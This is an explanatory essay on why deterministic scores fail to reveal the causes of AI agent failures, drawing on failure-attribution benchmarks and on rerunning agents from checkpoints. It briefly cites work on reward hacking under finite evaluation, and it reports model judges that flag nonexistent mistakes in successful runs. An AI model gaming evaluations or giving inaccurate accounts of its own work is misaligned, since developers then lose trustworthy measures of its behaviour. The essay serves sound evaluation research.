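In lecture notes for a Duke University course on information theory, Xie puts the result in words: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". *The Design of Global Correlation Quantifiers and Continuous Notions of Statistical Sufficiency* (2019) derives it for a fixed function of the data, which is what a deterministic scorer is. The derivation splits the information that the log and score jointly carry about the cause in two ways:

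I(C;L) + I(C;S|L) = I(C;S) + I(C;L|S)

Someone who has the log can compute the score, so the score adds nothing and I(C;S|L) is 0. This leaves

I(C;L) = I(C;S) + I(C;L|S)

The last term is the loss, which is how much someone who already has the score could still learn about the cause from the log. It is 0 when the score is a sufficient statistic, meaning it keeps everything in the log that bears on the cause. If the logs are enough to identify the cause of each of the 100 failed refunds, the two checks together lose 0.32 bits, all from the one remaining collision.

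van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, gives a version that needs no bits. Any decision that someone can base on the score, they can also base on the log, by computing the score first. So the best decision available from the log is never worse than the best available from the score.

The word "available" is important. Van Rooyen extends the result to people who may use only certain decision rules, such as fair ones, but leaves limits on computation for later work. Those limits matter a lot in practice. An engineer with ten minutes and a log of 3,000 steps may well find the cause of a failure more often from three good checks than from the log. The inequality allows this because it concerns what information the log contains, not how easy that information is to find.

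### Seven programs that look the same

The refund runs are invented, but an evaluator can also look for collisions in a real test design before running any model. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic puzzles. Each puzzle has facts, rules and a statement that is true, false or unknown, and a separate solver program works out the right answer. The test was meant to show whether a model changes its answer when an edit to the puzzle changes the right answer, and keeps its answer otherwise.

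Luo and colleagues wrote seven deterministic programs to stand in for models. One behaves ideally, and each of the other six has a fault. For example, one never changes its answer, another changes it after any edit, and a third always picks the same letter. They then added tests one kind at a time and counted how many groups of programs they could distinguish from the responses.

| Tests | Distinguishable groups | Faulty programs that look ideal |
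|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle only | 1 | 6 |
| Plus an edit that changes the right answer | 2 | 3 |
| Plus an edit that leaves it unchanged | 3 | 2 |
| Plus a second way of reading the model's answer | 5 | 1 |
| Plus all six ways of assigning the letters A, B and C to the answers | 7 | 0 |

All seven programs answer the original puzzle correctly, so each would get a perfect accuracy score. Removing any one of the four additions from the full design brings back at least one collision.

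Luo and colleagues prove that a set of tests identifies a property if and only if no two programs that differ in the property give the same responses to every test. Without such collisions, a lookup table from responses to the property is always right. Repeating the same tests cannot resolve a collision, because a flawed design "cannot be rescued by more data, only by a larger support", where the support is the set of tests.

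Two tests can be enough to tell the ideal program from the six faulty ones. An exhaustive search of the full design's 36 combinations of puzzle version, letter assignment and way of reading the answer found 26 pairs that are each sufficient. In every pair, one test uses the written answer after an edit that matters, and the other uses an answer read from the model's probabilities after an edit that doesn't. Telling the six faults from one another could take more tests.

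The distinction also matters for real models. Luo and colleagues tested two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on puzzles that covered every kind of change in the right answer. The models solved the original puzzle 62.0% of the time, but they solved it and responded properly to both edits only 32.4% of the time.

The proof covers only the seven programs on the list, and a program with some other fault might still look ideal. The list of four causes of failed refunds is limited in the same way. If some agents also fail because a customer gives the wrong order number, checks that perfectly separate the original four causes may not distinguish this fifth cause from one of them.

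### The same winner at different success rates

Scores can also leave out how well anything worked. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that restart a failed agent from a saved checkpoint and try several ways to recover, such as retrying the step or replacing the agent. One common measure, set agreement, is how often independent repeats produce the same best action or the same tie for best. Readers may mistake high agreement for evidence that the test has found a reliable way to recover.

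Suppose there are two recovery actions, and the record shows only which one did better in each round. In one case they succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and in another with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. If the outcomes are independent, the probabilities for a single round are:

| Outcome | Record | With 0.9 and 0.8 | With 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only action 1 succeeds | Action 1 wins | 0.18 | 0.18 |
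| Only action 2 succeeds | Action 2 wins | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Both succeed | Tie | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Both fail | Tie | 0.02 | 0.72 |

The record shows a tie 74% of the time in both cases, but nearly all the ties are shared successes in the first case and shared failures in the second. More rounds do not help distinguish the cases, because the running winner depends only on the difference between the two actions' success counts, which has the same distribution in both. Xu and colleagues prove the general result by turning every success into a failure and swapping the two actions, which changes the probabilities (p₁, p₂) into (1 − p₂, 1 − p₁) and leaves the difference unchanged. The average success rate of the two actions resolves the ambiguity, since it is 0.85 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

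They found the same problem in practice on RecoveryBench, a benchmark that starts agents from failed states. From each of 12 checkpoints, they tried three recovery actions eight times with each of three GPT-5.6 models, for 864 attempts. When each comparison used one attempt per action, the Luna model had 85.4% agreement but a success rate of only 1.4%. The comparisons matched only when all the actions had failed.

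Choosing a model by its agreement led to 1.3% success, compared with 6.5% when choosing by average outcome. That difference is very uncertain because there were only 12 checkpoints, but the explanation for the high agreement does not depend on it.

The success rates are an example of a collision, because a 0 could mean that the agent tried to recover and failed, or that it never gave a valid response. In 487 of the 864 attempts, the model failed to follow the test's protocol, and all but one of these got a reward of 0. Only 364 attempts reached the program that checks the result, and 46 of those succeeded, or about 13%. The 1.4% is therefore not a measure of how well Luna recovers from errors.

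Agreement can also fall while performance stays the same. On 24 planning tasks, Xu and colleagues raised the number of attempts per action from one to four. The model Terra's success rate stayed at about 76%, but its agreement dropped from 40.4% to 8.3% because more attempts break more ties.

Another test kept every outcome for each action but shuffled the records of which checkpoint each outcome came from. It covered 48 combinations of starting point and fault from runs of Qwen3-8B, and the conclusion for each was how the best observed actions compared with those that a reference favoured. Typically, 4 of the 48 conclusions (8%) changed when the same shuffle was applied to all the actions, and 6 (13%) changed when each action was shuffled separately. The totals for each action stayed the same, so the totals alone could not have determined the conclusions. A log that omits the checkpoint's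 identifier creates the same ambiguity.

### Three objections

A developer often has information about a failure that the score doesn't include. If the payment service was down all afternoon, a refund that failed at three o'clock probably failed because of a tool error. Knowing how common each cause is can also help a lot, and it accounts for all of the 40% success rate in guessing the cause from "fail" alone. If 95 of the 100 failures had been tool errors, always guessing "tool error" would be right 95% of the time.

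But that rule would miss the other five every time, and it would still give the same answer after someone repaired the tool. Prior knowledge removes a collision only if it rules out a cause completely, as when a simulated refund tool cannot return an error. The diagnosis then depends on that assumption being true.

Another objection is that nobody has to rely on one scorer. This is correct, and combining scorers is the most practical way to reduce collisions. The gain depends on how the checks divide the causes between them. Consider two different checks on the 100 refunds:

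- Did the agent make a payment it should not have made? (Yes for wrong orders and misread policies.)
- Did the agent refund the right order? (Yes for misread policies and for the correct runs.)

Separately, these allow 60% and 70% correct guesses, like the earlier pair. Together they allow 100%, because each of the four causes gives a different pair of answers. The earlier pair could never do this because an agent cannot refund the wrong order without paying out money, so one of the four possible pairs of answers never occurs. A developer who tests scorers one at a time could therefore easily choose the worse pair. Adding a check whose answer follows from the others, such as "did any balance change?" next to the payment check, does not improve the guesses.

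The most serious objection is that a score can be as detailed as the evaluator wants. A scorer that returns the whole log is deterministic and discards nothing. In van Rooyen's terms, it sits at the informative end of the scale, and a scorer that returns 0 for everything sits at the other end. The collision argument therefore doesn't show that deterministic scorers can never reveal a cause. It shows that a particular scorer cannot do so if its scores merge runs with different causes. (If two runs leave identical logs, even a complete copy of the log merges them.)

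A developer who gets the whole log still has to find the cause in it. For the 100 refunds, a single digit from 1 to 4 would be enough to identify the cause if each digit stood for a different one. But to return the right digit, the scorer needs a correct rule for recognising each cause in a log. Such a rule is easy to write for a refund on the wrong order and much harder to write for a misunderstood instruction.

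A model judge that reads the whole trajectory still loses information if it returns only one grade. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) points out that expecting otherwise confuses the evaluator's complexity with the amount of information in its output. The paper puts the limit at one bit per number returned, up to a constant factor. This holds only if each number has limited precision, which grades normally have. A grade from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, however much the judge has read.

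### What averaging loses

Like a partial-credit total, an average of several scores can hide which check failed. Suppose an evaluator gives a refund run one point for paying out money and one for not refunding the wrong order, then averages the two. Wrong-order runs and tool errors both get 0.5, and the other 40 runs get 1. The two checks allowed 90% correct guesses when reported separately, but their average allows only 70% because wrong orders and tool errors now get the same score.

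Unequal weights would prevent this one. With 0.6 for the payment and 0.4 for avoiding the wrong order, wrong-order runs score 0.6, tool errors 0.4 and the rest 1, and the developer is back to 90%. Averaging over runs loses the distinction again. The mean for all 100 runs is 0.72, but it would be the same if 70 agents had refunded the wrong order, 30 had paid the right one and no tool had failed. A team that watched only the mean would not notice that tool errors had fallen to zero while wrong-order refunds had risen from 40 to 70.

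*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from industrial maintenance. Turning on extended reasoning for an agent's planning model raised its clarity score from 61% to 92% and cut hallucinations from 12% to 5%, but did not improve data retrieval or the order of the agent's actions. An average of six equally weighted criteria would rise by about six points in this case. A team whose agent kept retrieving the wrong data might mistake that rise for progress on retrieval.

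An average can also rank a dangerous agent above a safer one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that this is possible for any set of positive weights. Suppose checking the refund policy has a weight of 0.2. An agent that never checks it but is otherwise perfect scores 0.8. An agent that scores 0.7 on everything, including the policy check, averages 0.7 and ranks lower. Raising the weight to 0.5 doesn't solve the problem, since the first agent then scores 0.5 and still beats one that scores 0.4 on everything.

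The paper concludes that an average may be used to rank systems that have already met the essential requirements, but not to decide whether they meet them. A shop could first reject any agent that breaks the policy rule too often, then compare the averages of the rest. Rabanser and colleagues separate results further, reporting twelve measures of reliability grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. This makes it harder to name a single best agent, but lets a developer see which measure fell.

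## What counts as the cause of a failure

We assumed that each of the 100 failed refunds had exactly one cause. In a real run, people use "the cause" to mean at least four things, and each may be a different step.

In another failed run on order 17, the shop's policy also has a 10-dollar fee for returned mattresses, and the shop allows only one refund per order.

| Step | Event | Role in the failure |
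|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer requests a refund on order 17 | |
| 2 | The agent looks up order 71 | First mistake |
| 3 | The agent notices and looks up order 17 (lamp, 60 dollars) | |
| 4 | The agent reads the policy and decides that the mattress fee applies | Earliest step whose correction would have changed the outcome |
| 5 | The agent refunds 50 dollars | Step after which recovery is impossible |
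| 6 | The agent tells the customer that the refund is complete | |
| 7 | The customer asks where the other 10 dollars went | First visible symptom |

Correcting step 4 or step 5 would have saved the run, but correcting step 2 would have made no difference because the agent had already fixed that mistake. A final-state comparison would show 50 dollars instead of the expected 60, and a check on the refund call would flag step 5. Neither would identify step 4, where the agent misread the policy.

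These steps can be far apart in real runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, labelled 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, the point of no return at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project folder failed silently at step 2. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place, and no error message appeared until step 23. Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable at the point of no return only in the sense that they saw no recovery from it, since a log cannot show that recovery was impossible.

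### Who&When and AgentRx

The best-known definition of a decisive step comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed runs by multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles take turns. Let Z(τ) be 1 if the run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run with that mistake corrected. The mistake is a decisive error if

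Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. In the corrected run, everything before step t stays the same, and the later actions change "to ensure correctness".

A log records only the original run, τ. The corrected run never happened, so a scorer needs some further assumption to infer from the log whether it would have succeeded. In Who&When, three experts made that judgment.

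*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal et al., 2026) uses a different definition. Annotators first mark every failure in a run, meaning every point where the agent did not make progress toward a correct outcome. They then choose the critical failure, the earliest one in the causal chain "from which the agent does not recover".

The two definitions can give different answers about an error that the agent later repaired. AgentRx excludes it. Under Who&When, the answer depends on how we read "to ensure correctness". If it means that every later action becomes correct, then correcting the lookup of order 71 also removes the policy mistake, and the harmless step 2 becomes the decisive error. Under this reading, the decisive error is nearly always the first mistake. Zhang and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they note that not every mistake leads to failure, but their wording allows it. *ReCast*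 (2026) avoids the problem by having the system itself continue from the corrected step.

Barke and colleagues give a real example, a Who&When run labeled as failing at step 3, where a web-browsing agent could not access some documents. The system later gave the job to a file-reading agent, which downloaded a file but then tried to open it at a path that didn't exist. Barke and colleagues therefore put the critical failure at step 33 and say that recovery was impossible from there. That seems too strong. The agent did not recover, but the file was still on the disk and a later step could have opened it.

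### Four difficult refunds

Both definitions resemble an older idea in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes the basic form: c caused e if e would not have occurred without c. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Four variants of the refund run show where the but-for test agrees with the two definitions and where it differs.

| Variant | Who&When, if all later steps become correct | But-for test, if the agent's other errors remain | AgentRx |
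|---|---|---|---|
| Early error, missed check | The early error | The early error or the missed check | The early error |
| Two errors, each sufficient | The earlier error | Neither | The earlier error |
| Repaired error, then a fatal one | The repaired error | The fatal error | The fatal error |
| Task the agent almost never completes | The first error | Usually none | The first error it did not repair |

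Suppose the agent misreads the price of the lamp as 80 dollars. Before issuing the refund, it opens a preview that shows "order total: 60", but it ignores this and refunds 80. Correcting either mistake would have saved the run. Under both definitions, the misreading is the cause because it came first. It is also the cause under the rules of *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which exclude steps that only carry out, pass on or expose an existing error. In one of the benchmark's travel-planning runs, an agent treated nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights, and a later check corrected the food budget but not the hotel error. The rule is reasonable for finding where an error began, but a developer might still prefer to fix the check, which could catch many other errors too.

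**Two sufficient errors.** Suppose the agent refunds 50 dollars instead of 60 and then, for an unrelated reason, changes the customer's address. Either error alone makes the final database wrong, so the run still fails if we correct only one of them. The but-for test therefore leads to the absurd conclusion that neither error caused the failure.

Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a standard example, which *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) repeats, several arsonists each drop a match when one would be enough to start the fire. Hitchcock (2007) reviewed attempts to repair the but-for test for such cases and found none entirely satisfactory. One option is to look for the smallest set of events that must change together to prevent the outcome, while other facts may stay as they were. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for investigating multi-agent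 incidents, uses such a definition, from Halpern and Pearl. In the refund example, this definition treats the wrong amount and the address change together as one cause. Another option is the NESS test from tort law, which counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Under this test, each error is a separate cause.

Under both, the run will still fail if a developer fixes only one error. The developer can't tell this from a label that lists only the earlier error. AgentRx keeps its full list of failures alongside the critical one, so the address change would still be on record.

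The lookup of order 71 in the first table is an example of a repaired error. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error, and *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in 36.9% of successful runs by research agents. A scorer that reports the first rule violation in a log will therefore often report one that did no lasting harm.

Suppose a refund requires ten separate calculations, and the agent gets all ten right in only 2% of attempts. In the recorded run, it makes its first error in the second calculation. If we correct that error and let the agent continue, it will probably make another in the remaining eight. By the but-for test, the error in the second calculation therefore did not cause the failure, even though it came first.

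This is preemption, which philosophers usually illustrate with two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and her throw is clearly a cause, even though Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, the second calculation ruined this refund, but correcting it would hardly improve the agent's pass rate. Someone who cares about the pass rate can instead measure how each step changes the probability of success, as *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) does.

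Sometimes no single step stands out as the cause. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In about 43% of the failed runs, they found no turning point, and the failure built up gradually.

### The step, the kind of fault and the responsible party

Even if everyone agrees on the step, they may not agree on what went wrong there or what needs fixing. Suppose the refund call asks for 50 dollars, and the expected amount is 60:

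| Why the agent asked for 50 dollars | Kind of fault | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|
| It applied the mattress fee to a lamp | Misread policy | Model |
| The harness cut off the policy before the word "mattresses" | Missing information | Surrounding software |
| The order record gave the wrong price | Wrong data | Environment |
| The policy did not say which products the fee covers | Ambiguous instruction | Task |
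| The lamp did cost 50 dollars, and the expected database was wrong | None by the agent | Scorer |

A deterministic check on the call would return "wrong amount" in all five cases. That describes the call correctly, but a developer who retrained the model in response would be fixing the wrong thing in four of them.

The definition also affects who gets the blame. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, so an agent that trusted a false order record made no mistake. When bad information first appears in a tool's result, *SearchAuditor* (2026) blames the call if the call was wrong, and otherwise the first step that misread or misused the result. In LongRCA Bench, the responsible agent can be different from the one that produced the decisive step.

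AgentRx sorts critical failures into nine kinds, including invalid tool calls, misread tool output, invented information and requests for which no tool exists. The mix depends heavily on the task. In 39 failed τ-bench runs, the most common kind was a request that lacked necessary information, at 33.3%. That kind never occurred in the 44 runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and read files. The most common kind in those runs was misread tool output, at 34.1%. Zhao and colleagues use broader groups. In 57.9% of their failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored or misused it. In 32.8% it lacked knowledge or skill, and 9.4% fell into their environment category.

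Counting visible errors can mislead readers about what starts a failure. Rahman and colleagues found that faulty actions, such as invalid commands and repeated steps, made up 45.1% of all errors. But only 35% of these faulty actions were new errors, and the rest followed from earlier ones. Among reasoning errors, 69% were new. A scorer that counts invalid commands would therefore mostly count the effects of earlier errors. These shares are approximate because language models classified the errors, and two of the models agreed only moderately on which errors were new.

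### Finding the step in practice

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and the other, Magentic-One, supplied 58 runs. The three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them before discussing the difficult cases.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. It either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and going step by step was best for finding the step, with 14.2%. The step result is barely better than random guessing, which would be right about 11.6% of the time, averaged over the same four test conditions.

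Those figures are early results from 2025. LongRCA Bench tested five methods using the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and they found the exact step in 30.4% to 36.4% of the Who&When runs. On the benchmark's own 1,140 runs, which average 156 steps, the same methods found it in 2.8% to 13.2%, and a new method found it in 24.1%.

AgentRx gives a model judge a list of constraint violations as well as the log. The system first writes constraints from the tool descriptions, any written policy, and what has happened so far in the run. Each constraint has a guard, which determines whether it applies to a step, and an assertion, which must be true if it does. For the refund, the guard could be "this step calls the refund tool", and the assertion "the amount equals the order total minus any fee that applies". Ordinary code checks some constraints, and a language model checks those that require interpretation.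 The system records each violation with its step and the evidence, and the judge uses this list to choose the critical failure and its kind. The AgentRx benchmark has 170 failed runs, including the 44 by Magentic-One, which come from Who&When.

With GPT-5 as the judge, adding the violations raised step accuracy on the τ-bench runs from 29.9% to 42.7%. The gain on the Magentic-One runs was much smaller, from 32.6% to 34.1%. This may be partly because τ-bench has a written policy from which to derive constraints and Magentic-One does not.

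A real violation can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned accordingly. The evidence pointed to a safety filter that blocked the run at step 51, and AgentRx named the filter as the cause, although the block was only a symptom. A deterministic scorer that stops at the violated rule would make the same error.

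### Several defensible answers

Low accuracy on Who&When may be partly due to its labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that a failure often has several reasonable attributions, because experts disagree about what a correct run would have looked like. In the paper's example, one analyst expects the system to search the web first, while another thinks it may start by writing code, so they blame different steps.

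To test this, In and colleagues had three experts independently label 289 runs. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked and were not told which perspective to take. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one.

In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at finding the cause of a failure than Who&When suggests. They asked models several times to identify the steps that caused a failure, ranked the steps by how often the models chose them, and compared this ranking with the experts' ranking. The models did far better than chance. This doesn't quite show that the old labels were the reason for the earlier results, because the new test also used newer models and a more lenient measure.

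The experts may have disagreed because nobody had told them which step to look for. Several studies that defined the step report much better agreement. *CUADebug* (2026) briefed its annotators on the difference between a final symptom and the earliest causal mistake, and they chose the same step in 85.8% of cases. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) asked two annotators to find the earliest decisive error in each of 102 failed coding runs. Their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

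But Wang and colleagues started with 500 runs and removed those with ambiguous tasks, those whose tests checked unstated requirements, and those with more than one failing test, since several failing tests might reflect several errors. The agreement therefore applies to failures that probably had one clear answer. A definition helps less without that last filter and on much longer runs. LongRCA Bench has detailed rules for repaired errors, missed checks and instructions passed between agents, yet pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time before experts resolved the differences. In 38.1% of pairs, their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

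A definition can settle which of several errors to name, but reviewers can still disagree about whether a step was an error at all. If one reviewer thinks the agent should have confirmed the amount with the customer before paying and another thinks this was unnecessary, they need a rule about confirmation, which "choose the earliest decisive error" doesn't provide.

The choice of the earliest error is also a convention. The root cause in *ReCast* is unique by definition, but correcting a later decisive error would also have saved the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes its convention explicit. If several repairs seem able to save a run, it chooses between them using rules about responsibility fixed in advance.

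Wang and colleagues also tested their labels on 30 of the runs by correcting the labelled step and letting the agent continue from there. The agent then succeeded in all 30, though they point out that this does not prove the step was the only cause. It would also help to know how many of the 30 would have succeeded if the agent had continued from the same point without the correction.

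## Finding a cause by rerunning the agent

Every causal claim about a failed run depends on what would have happened in a different run. For example, saying "the refund failed because the agent applied the mattress fee" implies that the refund would probably have gone through without the fee. You can't confirm this from the log, because it only records a run where the agent applied the fee.

Even a close reading of the log can't show what the agent would have done if it had understood the policy. It might have refunded 60 dollars correctly, or it might have gone on to refund the wrong order. To decide which is more likely, an evaluator has to assume something about the agent or run it again.

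### Two worlds with the same logs

Collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either. In *Learning What to Skip*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this for workflows in which several language models take turns. A typical workflow has a planner, two models that each draft an answer, a verifier that checks the drafts, and a summariser. A developer who wants to save money may ask whether the verifier is necessary.

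Let R_full be the reward when the whole workflow runs, and R_skip the reward when it runs without the verifier. Skipping is safe on a task if R_skip ≥ R_full. Suppose the developer has records only of complete runs, each with the task, the state of the workflow just before the verifier, the final reward and the cost. Two different worlds could have produced these records:

- In world 1, R_skip = R_full on every task, so the verifier makes no difference.
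- In world 2, R_skip < R_full on some of the tasks that the workflow solved, because the verifier repaired those answers.

The verifier ran every time, so R_skip appears nowhere in the records, and the records are the same in both worlds. Any rule that uses only these records must give the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them. This is a collision again, but between two worlds instead of two runs. (The proof requires that the workflow earn a reward above 0 on some tasks, since skipping a step can't make a reward of 0 any worse.)

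We can sometimes infer from a log what would have happened without a step, if we make an assumption about how the workflow operates. If the log shows that the verifier returned a draft unchanged, and the software just passes the draft on, then skipping the verifier would have produced the same answer. That inference is sound, but it relies on knowing how the software works as well as what the log shows.

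Xu and colleagues instead ran each task with and without the component, and used these pairs to train a controller that decides when to skip it. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, selectively skipping the verifier cut token use by 25.1%, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 66.4%. This small rise is possible because a verifier sometimes replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

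### Prefix values

Pairs of runs can answer a question about one component. To find where a long run went wrong, an evaluator can restart the agent after different steps and see how often it still succeeds. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, by Shen, Tang and colleagues, calls the chance of success from each point a prefix value:

V(hₜ) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from hₜ with its remaining budget

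Here hₜ is the history of the run up to and including step t, and the budget is the number of steps the agent may take. V(h₀) is the agent's usual pass rate on the task, and V at the end of a failed run is 0. To estimate V after step t, the evaluator does the following:

1. Start a fresh copy of the environment and repeat the recorded actions up to step t.
2. Check that every result matches the log.
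3. Give the agent the recorded messages and let it continue with the steps it has left.
4. Score the result, then repeat many times with fresh randomness. The share of successes is the estimate of V(hₜ).

The drop at step t is Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and its share of the total loss is Δₜ ÷ V(h₀). For a failed refund, the curve might look like this:

| Step | What the agent did | V after the step | Drop | Share of the loss |
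|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.60 | | |
| 1 | Looked up order 17 | 0.60 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Opened the refund policy | 0.55 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 3 | Decided that the mattress fee applied to the lamp | 0.10 | 0.45 | 75% |
| 4 | Previewed a refund of 50 dollars | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | Issued the refund | 0 | 0.10 | 17% |

The drops add up to 0.60 because V starts at 0.60 and ends at 0. If a step partly repairs an earlier mistake, V rises and the step's share is negative. In this run, a check on the refund call would flag step 5, but the agent had already lost most of its chance of success at step 3.

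Small drops take many continuations to measure. With 32 continuations from each point, the drop at step 3 is more than four times its standard error, but the drop at step 2 is less than half its standard error and could easily be noise. Measuring the drop at step 2 with a standard error half its size would take nearly 800 continuations from each point.

A drop also compares what the agent did with what it usually does, which may itself be wrong. Suppose the agent misreads the policy at step 3 a quarter of the time, and succeeds 70% of the time when it reads the policy correctly. Then V after step 2 is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.55, as in the table. Correcting step 3 would raise the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.70, a gain of 0.60, which is more than the drop of 0.45. If the agent misread the policy every time, V would already be 0.10 before step 3, and the misreading would cause no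 drop. Prefix values therefore help find steps that went worse than usual, but they are poor at finding mistakes the agent always makes.

### Testing judges' labels on coding runs

Shen and colleagues measured these curves for coding agents on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their first agent used Qwen3.6-27B with a simple scaffold and a limit of 100 steps. It attempted each task eight times and succeeded in 68% of the 1,200 runs. They took failed runs only from the 21 tasks it had solved between two and six times, because when an agent almost always fails a task, its chance of success has little room to fall. They ended up with curves for 47 failed runs.

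They first ran eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), then added more wherever V seemed to fall. This took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 for each failed run.

Four OpenAI models also read the logs of these runs and tried to find the earliest mistake, following instructions that Rahman and colleagues wrote for their own benchmark. This produced 188 answers, one from each judge for each run:

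| Judge's answer | Number |
|---|---|
| A step before the largest drop in V | 67 |
| The step with the largest drop (the decisive step) | 7 |
| A later step, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| A step after the point of no return | 43 |
| No mistake | 26 |

The point of no return is the earliest step from which V stayed below 0.15, with 95% confidence at each point Shen and colleagues tested.

They also tested the labels directly by estimating V just before and after each of the 95 different steps the judges had named. V did not drop at 64 of these steps, dropped by less than 0.2 at 27, and dropped by 0.2 or more at only 4.

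One run on the plotting library matplotlib shows how judges can miss the decisive step. After step 5, the agent was reading the right part of the code, and 9 of 32 continuations from that point succeeded. At step 6, it searched for a different class because it had decided the bug must be there, and none of the 32 continuations from that point succeeded. The search command itself was harmless. Three judges chose step 17, where the agent first wrote out its wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth chose step 49, where a test passed.

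The judges may still have been right about what counts as a mistake. They were asked for the earliest error that contributed to the failure, which need not be the step with the largest drop. Some of the 64 labels without a drop may be real errors that the agent nearly always made when rerun from that point. The measurements are also rough. With 16 continuations on each side, the minimum in this test, a real fall from 50% to 40% would show up as no drop about a third of the time.

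The measured decisive step is also uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated their own procedure, it found the exact step only 28% of the time, so even a judge that always knew the true decisive step would match the measured one in only about 50 of 188 answers. The observed 7 matches are far fewer than that, so measurement error can't explain most of the gap.

The mistakes the judges reported in successful runs are harder to defend. The two newest judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, although they were told to count only errors that lead to a wrong outcome. GPT-5.5 reported a mistake in 4 of the 10, and OpenAI o3 in 3.

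A human with a software engineering background and Claude Opus 5.5 also labelled 30 of the failed runs and the same 10 successful ones. The human flagged one successful run, and Claude flagged none. The researchers tested 10 of the human's labels and 12 of Claude's, but V did not drop at 5 of the human's or 9 of Claude's. Because the study had only one human annotator, it can't measure how much people would disagree.

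The pattern was similar for a second, weaker agent that used Qwen3.5-9B and succeeded in 34% of its runs. Across 60 failed runs, the judges named the decisive step in 14 of 240 answers, and V did not drop at 63% of the labelled steps tested.

Many of the failures also had no single turning point. In 17 of the first agent's 47 runs, one drop accounted for at least half of the total fall in V. In the other 30, the agent's chance of success fell more gradually. Even a perfect judge's answer will be somewhat arbitrary if it has to name one step in such a run.

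### What a restart gains

A prefix value can also help in deciding whether to abandon a run and start again. Shen and colleagues looked for the first point where a fresh attempt limited to the remaining steps had a chance of success at least 0.10 higher than continuing. They calculated that restarting there would raise the first agent's expected success on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because this would also interrupt runs that were going well.

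The calculation of the gain assumes that the agent never restarts a run that would have succeeded. Shen and colleagues tested part of it with 240 real restarts, eight for each of 30 failed runs. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. Restarting at the right point therefore seems to help, but finding that point took hundreds of continuations per run. A developer with enough compute for that could instead attempt the task many more times. The practical value of restarting depends on finding a way to estimate V with much less compute.

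### One agent, one budget, and an environment that repeats

V is specific to one agent with one budget. If we gave a stronger model the first three steps of the failed refund, it might notice that a lamp is not a mattress, and V after step 3 might be 0.80 instead of 0.10. The misreading in step 3 would be the same, but it would lower V by much less.

The budget matters because each continuation has only the steps the original run had left. Among the first agent's continuations, 31% ran out of steps, compared with 58% for the second agent. When Shen and colleagues restored the full 100 steps for ten of the second agent's runs, the largest drop came later in all ten. A late drop can therefore mean that the agent no longer had time to recover, even if it had made no new mistake.

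The method also requires an environment that behaves the same way each time. Shen and colleagues could exactly replay 70 of the 94 runs they tried (74%). In most of the others, a command printed something different the second time, such as a random token or a list in a different order. They dropped these runs because a continuation would have started from a different history. Their results therefore cover repeatable runs, on tasks of middling difficulty for the agent.

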